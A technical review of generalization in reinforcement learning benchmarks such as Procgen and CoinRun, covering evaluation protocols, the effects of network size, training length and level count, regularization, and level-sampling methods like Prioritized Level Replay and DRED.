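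An agent can beat random play without generalizing well. In Dodgeball, the agents scored 1.09 and random play scored 0.47, but a policy that cannot see the screen can learn to score 1.5. Comparison with random play is most useful for ruling out the claim that an agent generalizes, and researchers need a stronger comparison to show that it generalizes well.

Policy entropy is not a reliable substitute for comparing agents with a random player to see whether they have learned. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over its actions, and it is 2.71 when 15 actions are equally likely. Heist's agents had an entropy of 2.57, which correctly suggests that they had learned little. But Miner's agents scored five times as much as random play, and their entropy of 2.09 was still above the cutoff of 2.0 that Keshari used to flag possible failures to learn. Across the eight games, between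 32% and 66% of the entropy came from choosing among actions with identical effects, which does not indicate a failure to learn.

### What twelve codebases do

Keshari examined the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to find out which kind of score researchers usually report. Eleven of them tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of agents trained with PPO and similar algorithms. The published scores therefore probably do not have the problem that greedy action selection causes in Miner.

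However, in nine of the eleven, the code that runs the test did not explicitly set the rule. Three inherited sampling from a default setting, and six reused the code that plays the game during training. Of the other two, one set the rule directly and the other made it a documented option. Readers of the nine papers may have to trace the code to learn which policy was tested.

Those six projects, including the original Procgen code, also report a running average of recent test episodes collected during training. This average mixes results from several versions of the agent, so it lags behind the agent's final skill if the agent is still improving. Training scores are computed the same way, so comparing the two is fair, but neither measures a single finished agent. Keshari did not measure how much difference this makes. Keshari audited code rather than published results and does not claim that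 any published number is wrong.

### Which test levels come up

Unless a researcher fixes the random seed, Procgen selects different test levels each time, so the same agent can get different scores on two tests.

Keshari tested how much this matters by comparing the two networks in Heist, using agents trained for 25M timesteps. He calculated a p-value for the difference between the networks' held-out returns on each of three selections of 128 episodes. The p-values ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so at the usual threshold of 0.05, the choice of episodes could determine whether the results supported the claim that one network plays new levels better.

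When an agent gets the gem 30% of the time, the standard error of its mean return is about 0.4 points over 128 episodes and under 0.15 over 1,000. Training more agents does not remove this error if they all play the same small selection of levels, because an unusually easy selection raises all their scores together. Keshari recommends fixing the selection in advance and using the same one for every agent and for random play.

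### The limits of Keshari's study

The agents trained for only 8M timesteps, and their average normalized return on held-out levels was 0.19. Keshari also used 16 parallel copies of each game, compared with 64 in the Procgen paper's easy mode, and left out the usual reward rescaling. Better-trained agents tend to put more of their probability on a single action, which should make the choice between sampled and greedy actions matter less.

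Heist's problem persisted at 25M timesteps, though, so short training does not fully explain it. Cobbe and colleagues' agents also finished near 2 points on new easy-mode Heist levels, according to Keshari's reading of the Procgen paper's plots. Apparently, 200 levels are too few for PPO to begin generalizing in Heist.

Six runs per game were also too few to settle the results for BigFish and BossFight. Keshari planned the statistical analysis only after seeing a first set of results. The choice of test changed one count. Under greedy actions, a simpler test put three games at or below random play, while the planned test put two clearly below it. The study covers only PPO and half of the Procgen games. The Miner result does not apply to Q-learning agents, because they normally act greedily.

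### The protocols in 2025 and 2026

The 200-level protocol is still used regularly, and most researchers keep to its 25M timesteps. They follow the 500-level hard-mode protocol less closely. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the standard 500 levels but only four games. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) trained on 1,000 hard levels for 100M timesteps, which is twice the recommended number of levels and half the recommended timesteps. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) also trained for 100M timesteps, but they give the number of hard levels as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another. "Hard-mode generalization" can therefore refer to different tests in different papers.

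*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains on 200 levels of each game, 100 easy and 100 hard, and then scores greedy agents on those same levels. It therefore does not measure a generalization gap.

Recent test scores under the easy-mode protocol vary widely. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports a mean normalized return on new levels of 0.40 for its new method and 0.33 for PPO. Many papers now report the interquartile mean instead, which averages the middle half of the scores. On that measure, the two methods score 0.39 and 0.27. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.40 for its best PPO agent.

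The best result in the 2026 paper by Trumpp and colleagues is much higher, at 0.674. Their agent used a modified IMPALA-CNN with four times the usual number of filters and took images of 112 by 112 pixels as input instead of 64 by 64. Its training score was about 0.9, leaving a gap of about 0.23. The agent still trained on 200 levels, so the protocol itself does not limit scores to 0.40.

The interquartile mean is less sensitive to a few extreme results, but it can hide the kind of failure that Keshari found. If agents do no better than random play in two or three games out of sixteen, those scores may all fall in the bottom quarter, which the average leaves out. Reporting each game's score next to the score from random play would reveal such failures.

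When Trumpp and colleagues also trained agents on unlimited levels, larger images still helped their modified network, but by less than with 200 levels. They had expected this, because agents that see the full range of levels in training have less to gain on unfamiliar ones. The benefit they measured with 200 levels therefore depends partly on the small number of training levels.

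## Network size, training length and the number of levels

The benefit of a better network depends on the number of training levels, N. The best evidence comes from the CoinRun study, because Cobbe and colleagues trained both Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN on every training set.

### Two networks on the same CoinRun levels

The table shows IMPALA-CNN's lead over Nature-CNN in percentage points. IMPALA-CNN's lead on new levels is the sum of its lead on the training levels and how much smaller its generalization gap was.

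| Training levels | Lead on new levels | Part from better play on training levels | Part from a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 500 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| 4,000 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 8,000 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| 16,000 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 8.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 |

With 100 training levels, the choice of network made no measurable difference, perhaps because that is too few for either network to tell useful cues from accidental ones. With 500, IMPALA-CNN led by nearly 10 points, mostly because more of its skill carried over to new levels. With 16,000, Nature-CNN did almost as well on new levels as on training levels, and most of IMPALA-CNN's remaining lead came from playing better on both. Comparing the two networks at a single number of levels could therefore have shown no difference or a very large one.

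IMPALA-CNN did slightly better on new levels after training on 500 levels (80.3%) than Nature-CNN did after training on 4,000 (78.4%). It also did slightly better with 1,000 levels than Nature-CNN did with 8,000. In that range, switching from Nature-CNN to IMPALA-CNN helped about as much as training on eight times as many levels. With 2,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN reached 90.9%, about the same as Nature-CNN with unlimited levels.

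IMPALA-CNN's lead shrank after 4,000 levels partly because it was already completing 96% of new levels and had little room to improve. Measured by failure rates, however, its advantage grew up to several thousand levels and then stayed roughly constant. Nature-CNN failed 1.5 times as many new levels as IMPALA-CNN when both trained on 500 levels, 5.2 times as many when they trained on 4,000, and 5.8 times as many with unlimited levels.

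Some of IMPALA-CNN's lead may also come from learning speed, since it learned much faster than Nature-CNN on unlimited levels and every agent stopped training at 256M timesteps. Nature-CNN might have caught up somewhat in a longer run, but Cobbe and colleagues did not report one.

These results are weak evidence about network size, because the two networks also differ in depth and in IMPALA-CNN's residual connections. They may also have similar parameter counts. Nature-CNN's standard layers have about 600,000 parameters for a 64 by 64 image, and Trumpp and colleagues count 626,256 in their version of IMPALA-CNN.

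Cobbe and colleagues also tried IMPALA-Large, a network of the same type with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer. (Each channel is an output map that records where in the image a particular pattern appears.) It did better than IMPALA-CNN with both 500 levels and unlimited levels. Making the network even larger brought diminishing returns. They did not test IMPALA-Large at the other training set sizes, so we can't tell from their results whether its advantage would also peak at a few thousand levels.

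### Wider networks in Procgen

The Procgen paper has a cleaner test of network size. Cobbe and colleagues kept IMPALA-CNN's design and multiplied the number of channels in every layer by 1, 2 or 4. They divided the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, by the square root of that multiplier, so it was 0.0005 at standard width, about 0.00035 at double width and 0.00025 at quadruple width. They also trained Nature-CNN with a learning rate of 0.0005.

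Networks of different widths were trained either on 500 levels or on the full distribution of levels, in hard mode, with three runs per condition. Wider networks did substantially better in both cases, though the gain varied by game. Agents trained on the full distribution had no fixed set of levels to memorize, so some of the benefit of width must come from learning the game better or faster, and not only from overfitting less.

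Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train in Procgen. In the original CoinRun, the same design completed 90% of levels when trained on an unlimited supply of them, so its CoinRun curve is a poor guide to its performance in Procgen.

Cobbe and colleagues estimate that multiplying the channels by k multiplies the number of parameters by about k². This holds for the convolutional layers, but in Trumpp and colleagues' version of the network, doubling the channels raises the total from 626,256 to 1,441,680, a factor of 2.3. Most of the parameters are in the fully connected layer after the convolutions, which only doubles in size, so "four times as large" can mean different things in different papers.

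The width experiment used only two training conditions, 500 levels and unlimited levels. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, tested the same three widths on 500 levels in six Procgen games. Their own training method, which blends pairs of images, beat ordinary PPO at every width. They varied the number of levels in a separate experiment but did not repeat it at each width, so their results cannot show whether a wider network needs fewer levels.

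### Architecture with 200 levels

Later work suggests that the location of a network's parameters can matter more than their number. In *Impoola*, Trumpp and colleagues modified IMPALA-CNN, whose convolutional layers produce 64 maps of 8 by 8 values at double width. The standard network passes all 4,096 values to a fully connected layer, which needs over a million parameters. Impoola-CNN first averages each map to a single number, so the same layer receives 64 values and needs 16,640 parameters.

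This cuts the total from 1,441,680 parameters to 409,488. Computation per image falls by less than 1%, because the convolutional layers account for nearly all of it. The researchers got the idea after a programming mistake removed most of that fully connected layer and the agent still played well.

IMPALA-CNN and Impoola-CNN were both tested with PPO on all sixteen games, using 200 easy training levels, 25M timesteps and five runs per game. The widest Impoola-CNN scored 17% higher on new levels than the widest IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer parameters. At double width, the two networks scored similarly on the training levels, but the gap was larger on new levels, so the change in design mainly improved generalization.

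In hard mode, by contrast, Impoola-CNN also did better on the training levels when trained on 1,000 levels for 100M timesteps, and it kept an advantage when agents trained on the full distribution. As with network width in Procgen, part of the benefit does not depend on having few levels.

Trumpp and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because it makes the network less sensitive to where things are on the screen. When they shifted all the fish in BigFish by a few pixels, the action probabilities changed much less with Impoola-CNN. Impoola-CNN also helped most in games where the view does not follow the player. In easy-mode CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the player, IMPALA-CNN had an advantage, especially early in training. That advantage shrank in hard mode.

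Keshari also compared two networks of similar size: his multi-scale network, with 521,000 parameters, and the standard IMPALA-CNN, with 622,000. The better one depended on the game. After 8M timesteps on 200 levels, the multi-scale network averaged 4.42 on new BigFish levels, against 1.22 for the standard one. In CoinRun, the multi-scale network did worse, with 5.10 against 6.35. These averages come from only three runs per network.

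The largest reported gain comes from Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*. They started from VSOP, an algorithm that randomly switches off parts of the network during training to encourage exploration. They gave the agent its last eight images instead of one, and used convolutions over time as well as space. A larger version received 16 images and had twice as many channels.

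With 200 easy levels and 25M timesteps, the larger version of VSOP raised the mean normalized return on new levels from 0.42 to 0.64. Jesson and Jiang describe this as a 37.9% cut in the "optimality gap", the average shortfall from a score of 1, which fell from 0.58 to 0.36. This is a different measure from the generalization gap, and how that gap changed is unknown because they report only test scores. The larger version did about as well as plain VSOP in Jumper and CaveFlyer, and worse in Plunder.

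The improvement may not be due to width alone. The larger version also used more images, smaller batches, a lower learning rate and fewer passes over each batch. Jesson and Jiang acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of width from that of the extra images.

They also gave PPO the eight images and the new convolutions, which did not help overall and hurt in some games. They suggest that PPO collects too little new information to make use of a larger network, and that larger networks are more prone to memorizing repeated data. But their modified PPO agent had the standard number of channels, so this experiment did not test width. Test scores improved when Cobbe and colleagues, and separately Trumpp and colleagues, widened PPO's network. The idea about memorization is still worth testing, because most experiments with few levels repeat their data an enormous number of times.

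### Repetition under a fixed budget

CoinRun's fixed budget allowed about 20,000 visits per level with 100 training levels but only about 125 with 16,000. Equalizing visits per level would be hard. Giving each of 16,000 levels 20,000 visits would take about 41 billion timesteps, 160 times the original budget. Limiting the 100-level agent to 125 visits per level would cut its training to 1.6M timesteps. At CoinRun's batch size, PPO would update the policy about 24 times in that run, probably too few to learn the game at all. The comparison would then mostly measure the effect of training length.

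A more practical approach is to keep N fixed and test the agent repeatedly during training. If test scores rise and then fall, further training on the same levels is hurting generalization. If test scores level off while training scores keep rising, as in the Sonic experiments, the extra training neither helps nor hurts generalization.

### Longer runs on 200 levels

Keshari got very different outcomes. Besides the 8M-timestep runs, he trained new agents for 25M timesteps in three games, also on 200 easy levels. The table gives mean returns, averaged over both networks.

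| Game | Timesteps | Training levels | New levels | Gap | Random play on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 8M | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.67 |
| StarPilot | 25M | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| FruitBot | 8M | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | −2.66 |
| FruitBot | 25M | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 | −2.66 |
| Heist | 8M | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 |
| Heist | 25M | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.15 |

The gap was wider after 25M timesteps in all three games, but this was a bad sign only in FruitBot and Heist. In StarPilot, the return on new levels rose by about half, so the longer runs were clearly worthwhile. In FruitBot, the return on new levels fell by nearly 2 points while the training return rose, as one would expect if agents had begun to memorize the training levels. In Heist, the agents got much better at the training levels but stayed near chance on new ones.

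The network comparison in Heist also changed with longer training. After 8M timesteps, the gaps were similar, at 1.47 for IMPALA-CNN and 1.61 for the multi-scale network. After 25M, they were 4.47 and 3.41, respectively. Neither network did clearly better than random play on new levels, so the multi-scale network's smaller gap does not show that it generalizes better in Heist.

The 8M and 25M runs also differed in batch size. The 8M runs used 16 parallel copies of the game and the 25M runs used 256, so the longer runs' batches were 16 times as large. The longer runs updated the policy only about 381 times, compared with 1,953 in the shorter ones. Keshari therefore treats this as a comparison between two configurations. The fall in FruitBot could come from more repetition, larger batches, fewer updates or some combination of these.

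### When PPO stops improving

The number of parallel copies of the game can have a large effect on long runs. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) studied why PPO agents often stop improving well below the best possible score. They argue that PPO changes the policy too much in response to each batch. A batch is a sample of play, so it gives a noisy estimate of which changes would help. Large changes based on that estimate can leave the policy moving back and forth around a good solution without getting closer.

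They tested this on a fixed set of 512 generated robot bodies, each of which has to reach a goal. Once an agent had stalled, they constrained its policy to stay closer to earlier versions of itself between batches. The agent immediately started improving again and eventually did as well as agents trained with the tighter constraint from the start. Loosening the constraint brought performance back down. The stalled networks could therefore still learn, and the training data still contained something to learn from.

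Adding parallel copies has a similar effect, because larger batches are less noisy and the policy changes less often for a given amount of play. Beukman and colleagues showed this in Kinetix, which generates two-dimensional physics tasks. Agents trained with the default 2,048 copies stopped improving before 10 billion timesteps and then got worse, while those trained with just over a million copies, spread over 128 GPUs, kept improving up to a trillion timesteps.

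Plateaus in level-count experiments are hard to interpret. If an agent trained on 1,000 levels stops improving, it may have learned all it can from those levels, or PPO's settings may be limiting its progress. Two studies that use the same levels and network but different numbers of parallel copies of the game could disagree about how long training remains useful.

However, Kinetix agents trained on freshly generated tasks, and Beukman and colleagues did not measure a generalization gap at any fixed N. A larger batch should give a better estimate of how to improve on the training levels, but it contains no information about other levels. With 100 training levels and 256 copies, several copies must be playing the same level. Extra parallelism might therefore raise training scores without improving test scores much. Beukman and colleagues also limited their analysis to tasks with frequent rewards,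 while CoinRun, Maze and Heist give a reward only at the end.

### Losing the ability to learn

Plasticity loss could also cause a plateau. Juliani and Ash distinguish it from overfitting because fixing plasticity loss should improve both training and test performance, whereas overfitting improves training performance at the expense of test performance. By that standard, Keshari's FruitBot result looks more like overfitting.

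Juliani and Ash trained agents on CoinRun in ten rounds, introducing 100 levels in each. Agents that kept their weights between rounds did worse than agents that started each round from scratch, whether new levels replaced the old ones or were added to them. When levels were added, all the agents had 1,000 levels in the final round, but those that had kept their weights still did worse, despite having trained ten times as long in total.

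This is good evidence that more training can hurt when the levels arrive in stages. It is weaker evidence about the usual experiment, in which the training set stays the same. Juliani and Ash saw no collapse when they trained for longer within a single round in preliminary runs, so they attribute the later decline to plasticity loss after the levels changed. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels also meets new ones constantly, but it sees a broad mixture from the start. Juliani and Ash did not test whether that causes the same problem.

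Methods that preserve plasticity have had mixed results on new levels. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, fixed the plasticity loss on training levels in Juliani and Ash's grid world but helped inconsistently on test levels. Trumpp and colleagues tried ReDo, which resets inactive neurons, with 200 Procgen levels and found no improvement. They suspect that ReDo suits other algorithms better and that 25M timesteps may be too short for it to matter. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) links plasticity loss in PPO to how widely the policy spreads its actions, but it covers continuous control rather than Procgen.

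A larger N might protect against plasticity loss. Beukman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by McLean and colleagues in which training on more tasks reduced this loss. That study compared only 10 and 50 robot tasks, far fewer than the levels used in most Procgen experiments.

### Combinations nobody has tested

The main experiments each vary one or two of the three factors. All of them use PPO except Jesson and Jiang's main experiment.

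| Experiment | Training levels | Networks | Timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, CoinRun | 100 to 16,000, and unlimited | Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN | 256M |
| Cobbe and colleagues, Procgen level sweep | 100 to 100,000 | IMPALA-CNN | 200M |
| Cobbe and colleagues, Procgen width test | 500, and unlimited | Nature-CNN, and IMPALA-CNN at three widths | 200M |
| Trumpp and colleagues, easy mode | 200 | IMPALA-CNN and Impoola-CNN at several widths | 25M |
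| Jesson and Jiang | 200 | Three versions of VSOP's network | 25M |
| Keshari | 200 | IMPALA-CNN and a multi-scale network | 8M, and 25M with more parallel copies |

Only the CoinRun study tested more than one network across a wide range of N, and it used one fairly easy game. None of these experiments varied network width, training length and N together, so it is unknown whether a wider network needs fewer levels to reach a given gap in Procgen, or whether long training on a small set harms generalization more in wide networks, as Jesson and Jiang's idea about memorization would predict.

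An experiment to find out would be feasible. Testing three network widths and five values of N on sixteen games, with three runs of each combination, would take 720 runs. At Cobbe and colleagues' estimate of 3 GPU-hours per easy-mode run, that is 2,160 GPU-hours, plus extra time for the wider networks, compared with about 1,150 for the standard hard-mode test. Studying training length would add little compute, because researchers could test each agent at several points during a single run. They would need to keep the number of parallel copies the same throughout. Ideally, they would also repeat a few conditions with more copies to check whether any plateau comes from PPO itself.

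## Raising test scores without adding levels

New levels take almost no effort to make in CoinRun or Procgen, but hand-made levels, like those in the Sonic games, take skilled work. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to raise test scores with the levels they already have. They can use a larger network, discourage memorization during training, choose more carefully which level the agent plays next, or build extra levels from the existing ones.

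### Regularization on 500 CoinRun levels

Regularization techniques stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Cobbe and colleagues tested six of them in the CoinRun study, using IMPALA-CNN and a fixed set of 500 levels.

Four of the methods came from supervised learning. An L2 penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the network's weights, so training keeps them small unless larger ones reduce the rest of the loss by more. The best penalty strength was 10⁻⁴. Dropout sets a random fraction of the network's internal signals to zero during training, so the network can't depend on any one of them. It worked best with a fraction of 0.1, but helped less than the L2 penalty. Data augmentation alters the training images, in this case by covering random rectangles in them with random colours, which makes it harder to recognize a level from a few details. Batch normalization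 rescales the signals in each layer by their average and spread in the current batch. Because these differ between batches, it also adds a little noise.

The other two techniques made the agent's play more random. In one, a random action replaced the agent's own choice with a fixed probability. In the other, the researchers raised PPO's entropy bonus, a term that rewards the agent for spreading probability over several actions. (Their ordinary agents already had a small bonus of 0.01.)

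All six methods improved generalization, and the two kinds of random play helped most. A plausible reason is that random actions interrupt any sequence of moves an agent has memorized, so it has to learn to recover. Cobbe and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in games that are already random. They also note that Zhang and colleagues found that added randomness often failed to prevent overfitting in mazes.

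Agents trained with masked patches, batch normalization and an L2 penalty together did only slightly better on new levels than agents trained with just one of these. Cobbe and colleagues say this suggests that all three address similar causes of overfitting. They also had little success combining random play with the other techniques, and did not know why.

Agents with dropout or extra randomness learned more slowly, so they trained for 512 million timesteps, while those with an L2 penalty trained for 256 million. Some of the apparent advantage of extra randomness over the L2 penalty in the ranking could therefore come from longer training.

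### When noise hurts

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, used the same 500 levels and tested their agents on new levels of the highest difficulty. All their agents had an L2 penalty and masked patches. Adding dropout lowered the test score, and adding batch normalization lowered it more, although Cobbe and colleagues' best agent had combined batch normalization with an L2 penalty and masked patches. Each method had only three runs, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

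Igl and colleagues' explanation is that noise inside the network harms reinforcement learning in ways it can't harm supervised learning. Noise doesn't change a supervised network's training data, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates the data, so noise can make the agent jump into a saw and end the episode before it sees what comes next. Noise also disturbs the network's predictions of future reward and the ratio of new to old action probabilities, both of which PPO uses in its updates.

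Their remedy turns the noise off while the agent collects gameplay data and predicts rewards, but keeps it on for part of the policy update. They added an information bottleneck, which penalizes the network for keeping more detail about each image than it needs. The combination clearly beat the agents with only an L2 penalty and masked patches. It also helped in a MiniGrid task with unlimited levels, so part of the benefit is unrelated to a shortage of levels. In that task, it solved 43% of two-room layouts, while the other methods solved under 3%.

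Regularization still helps in recent work. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* added a penalty on complex policies to PPO in four hard-mode Procgen games. The penalty improved final test performance in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and agents learned faster in Jumper.

### Converting a gain into levels

A generalization curve makes it possible to express such gains as a number of levels. Suppose an agent with an improved training method completes a share s of new levels. Its equivalent number of levels, N_eq, is the number that ordinary training would need to reach the same s. If s falls between two measured points, s₁ at N₁ levels and s₂ at N₂, and success rises in a straight line against the logarithm of N, then

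N_eq = N₁ × (N₂ / N₁)^((s − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁))

IMPALA-CNN completed 80.3% of new CoinRun levels after training on 500, 84.8% after 1,000 and 90.9% after 2,000. A method that raised the score at 500 levels by 3 points, to 83.3%, would have an N_eq of 500 × 2^(3.0/4.5), or about 790, so it would have the same effect as adding about 290 levels. To match training on 2,000 levels, it would have to add 10.6 points.

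These conversions are rough. The score at 1,000 levels had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across runs, and shifting it by that much up or down changes the estimate from 790 to about 680 or 1,060. They also depend on the curve's slope. Nature-CNN gained only 2 points between 500 and 1,000 levels, so on its curve the same 3-point improvement equals the gain from about 750 extra levels.

Cobbe and colleagues published the gains from regularization only as plots, but *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) gives numbers for a similar experiment. Bertran and colleagues trained every agent on 500 CoinRun levels for 256M timesteps, except one group with unlimited levels. Their network was IMPALA-CNN with an LSTM and batch normalization. The table converts their mean returns into percentages of levels completed.

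| Method | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization only | 97.4 | 74.7 | 22.7 |
| With L2 penalty | 95.6 | 74.9 | 20.7 |
| With L2 penalty and masked patches | 93.6 | 79.9 | 13.7 |
| Policy ensemble | 95.4 | 82.3 | 13.1 |
| Unlimited levels | 91.4 | 90.5 | 0.9 |

The L2 penalty narrowed the gap by 2 points, almost entirely by making agents worse on the training levels. These agents already had batch normalization, so the result fits Cobbe and colleagues' finding that the effects of such techniques overlap.

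Bertran and colleagues' own method, the policy ensemble, splits the 500 levels into groups and trains a separate policy for each group on top of a shared network. The agent acts on the average of these policies, so a risky jump that works in only one group's levels gets little weight.

On Cobbe and colleagues' IMPALA-CNN curve, 74.7% corresponds to about 260 training levels and 82.3% to about 680, so the ensemble helped about as much as training on 2.6 times as many levels. However, Cobbe and colleagues' agents had no LSTM, and with unlimited training levels they completed 98% of new levels, compared with 90.5% for Bertran and colleagues' agents. A curve for Bertran and colleagues' own network might be flatter, in which case the ensemble would match a larger increase in levels. The ensemble closed only about half of the gap between 74.7% and the 90.5% reached with unlimited levels.

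The conversion is less reliable for dropout and random play because those agents trained twice as long as the agents on the curve. If ordinary agents with 500 levels had reached 82% after 512M, the conversion would overstate the new method's gain by 1.7 points. If longer training had lowered their score, as in Keshari's FruitBot runs, the conversion would understate the method's benefit. A fair conversion requires a whole curve measured at 512M.

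### Prioritized Level Replay

The experiments so far picked training levels at random, with equal probability. *Prioritized Level Replay* keeps the same levels but has the agent play the most useful ones more often. The method, PLR for short, works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm chooses between an unseen training level and a familiar one. The chance of a familiar level equals the share of the training set that the agent has already seen, so eventually every episode is a replay.
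2. After the episode, the level gets a score for how much the agent could still learn from it. The score is the average size of the advantages, ignoring their sign, or roughly how wrong the network was about how well the agent would do.
3. The algorithm ranks the levels by score and mostly replays those at the top.
4. It reserves some replays for levels that the agent has not played recently, so that their scores stay up to date.

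The score is higher for levels that the agent wins only some of the time. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for winning, and the network correctly predicts the chance of winning. If the agent wins half the time, the prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in every episode. If it wins 1% or 99% of the time, the average error is only about 0.02. Levels that are far too hard therefore get low scores until the agent has learned enough from other levels to win them occasionally.

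In the Procgen experiments, levels were weighted by 1/rank¹⁰. The second-ranked level had less than a thousandth of the weight of the first, so nearly all score-based replays went to whichever level ranked first at the time. Once the agent learns to predict its results on that level, the level's score drops and another takes its place.

With a ranking this steep, old scores are a serious problem. A level that was too hard early in training could keep its low score long after the agent had become good enough to learn from it. One replay in ten therefore ignored the scores and favoured levels in proportion to the time since the agent last played them. Combining the two methods was essential, since using only the scores, or only the time since the last visit, gave considerably worse results than picking levels at random.

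Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, stresses that the method needs only a way to return to a particular level, which a seed provides. It doesn't require control over the generator or a measure of difficulty.

### Results with 200 Procgen levels

The researchers tested PLR under the standard easy-mode protocol, with ten runs per game. They also combined it with UCB-DrAC, a method that automatically chooses how to alter the images the agent sees. The table gives mean returns on new levels for seven of the sixteen games. The last row gives the average across all sixteen, with each game's return expressed as a percentage of its return under random sampling.

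| Game | Random sampling | PLR | UCB-DrAC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Leaper | 4.2 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Plunder | 5.1 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Dodgeball | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Heist | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Average, all games | 100% | 128.3% | 129.8% | 176.4% |

PLR improved test returns significantly in ten of the sixteen games, but the averages make the typical gain look larger than it was. The test return on BigFish nearly tripled, and without that game PLR's average gain falls from 28% to 17%. The median gain was about 9%. Leaving out BigFish and Dodgeball cuts the combined method's average gain from 76% to about 30%.

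Still, some gains do add up when PLR is combined with UCB-DrAC, unlike those from most of the CoinRun techniques. In Heist, neither method alone scored much better than random play, which Keshari measured at 3.15, but together they reached 4.9. In hard mode, the average gain was 35% with PLR alone and 83% with both methods. PLR changes which levels the agent plays and UCB-DrAC changes what the images look like, so they may address different causes of overfitting.

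These gains can't be converted into a number of levels because there is no generalization curve for easy mode. The closest comparison is from a MiniGrid game in which the agent has to find keys and clear blocked doors. PLR agents with 6,000 training levels outscored agents that sampled at random from all of the roughly 4 billion possible levels. The random-sampling agents were evidently not held back by the number of levels. The levels came in six difficulties, and these agents spent much of their training on ones they could not yet handle.

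Extra levels can still help PLR. In another MiniGrid game, a version of PLR that drew on the full supply of levels did better than one limited to a fixed set of 4,000. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) similarly mixes replayed levels with newly generated ones.

The scoring rule could also be improved. In *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay*, Korshunova, Jiang and colleagues tried scoring levels by how much the agent's returns vary, to avoid certain problems with using prediction errors.

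### When replay changes the task

An agent that plays some levels much more than others no longer trains on the mixture of levels it will face in the test. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) found that PLR did not beat random sampling on new levels in three of the sixteen Procgen games. One was Miner, where the original PLR study had reported a small improvement, from 8.7 to 9.6.

Garcin and colleagues then increased the number of training levels in Miner. With random sampling, the generalization gap shrank because test scores rose, but with PLR it shrank because training scores fell, and test scores stopped improving. The agents trained with PLR still had a high average score on the mixture of levels that PLR sampled, but a lower one when every training level counted equally. Garcin and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the shift-induced gap.

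### Generating extra levels from the training set

Garcin and colleagues' own method, data-regularised environment design (DRED), creates new levels that resemble the original ones. *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presented an earlier version, self-supervised environment design (SSED).

DRED starts with 512 levels of a MiniGrid navigation game. The agent has to find a goal but sees only the tiles next to itself. Moss tiles are more common near the goal and lava tiles far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. Before training the agent, DRED trains a variational autoencoder on the 512 levels. This network compresses each level into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the level from them. Blending the numbers for two levels and decoding the result gives a new level with features of both.

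The agent tries out each new level without learning from it. DRED keeps the level only if the agent solves it at least once, which rules out impossible levels, and if the level scores well enough on PLR's measure to join the other generated levels. Early in training, the agent plays mostly the original 512 levels, and the share of generated levels grows gradually.

DRED's agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on 2,048 held-out levels. The advantage was larger on levels unlike most of the training set. DRED's agents also solved three times as many levels as the next best method on layouts nine times as large. All the agents that used a training set had the same 512 levels, so we can't tell from these results how many real levels the generated ones could replace.

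### Learning levels that do not fit the task

Several other generators did badly in this game, even though they gave agents an enormous variety of levels. Domain randomization places objects at random within set limits. A variant of PLR replays the most useful of these random levels. ACCEL makes small edits to levels that already have high scores. None of these methods is designed to preserve the relationship between the moss and the goal, and following moss doesn't help in a level where it leads away from the goal.

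Garcin and colleagues named this failure over-generalisation in the 2023 paper. The agents learned to play their own training levels well, but many of those levels did not fit the task. The agents scored poorly on both the 512 original levels and the held-out ones, so their generalization gap was small.

Even when Garcin and colleagues gave ACCEL the 512 original levels to edit, its edits soon drifted away from the task. A version that made the same kind of edits but phased them in gradually, as DRED does, performed much better. Only DRED with the autoencoder did better still, so both the timing of the generated levels and their resemblance to the originals matter.

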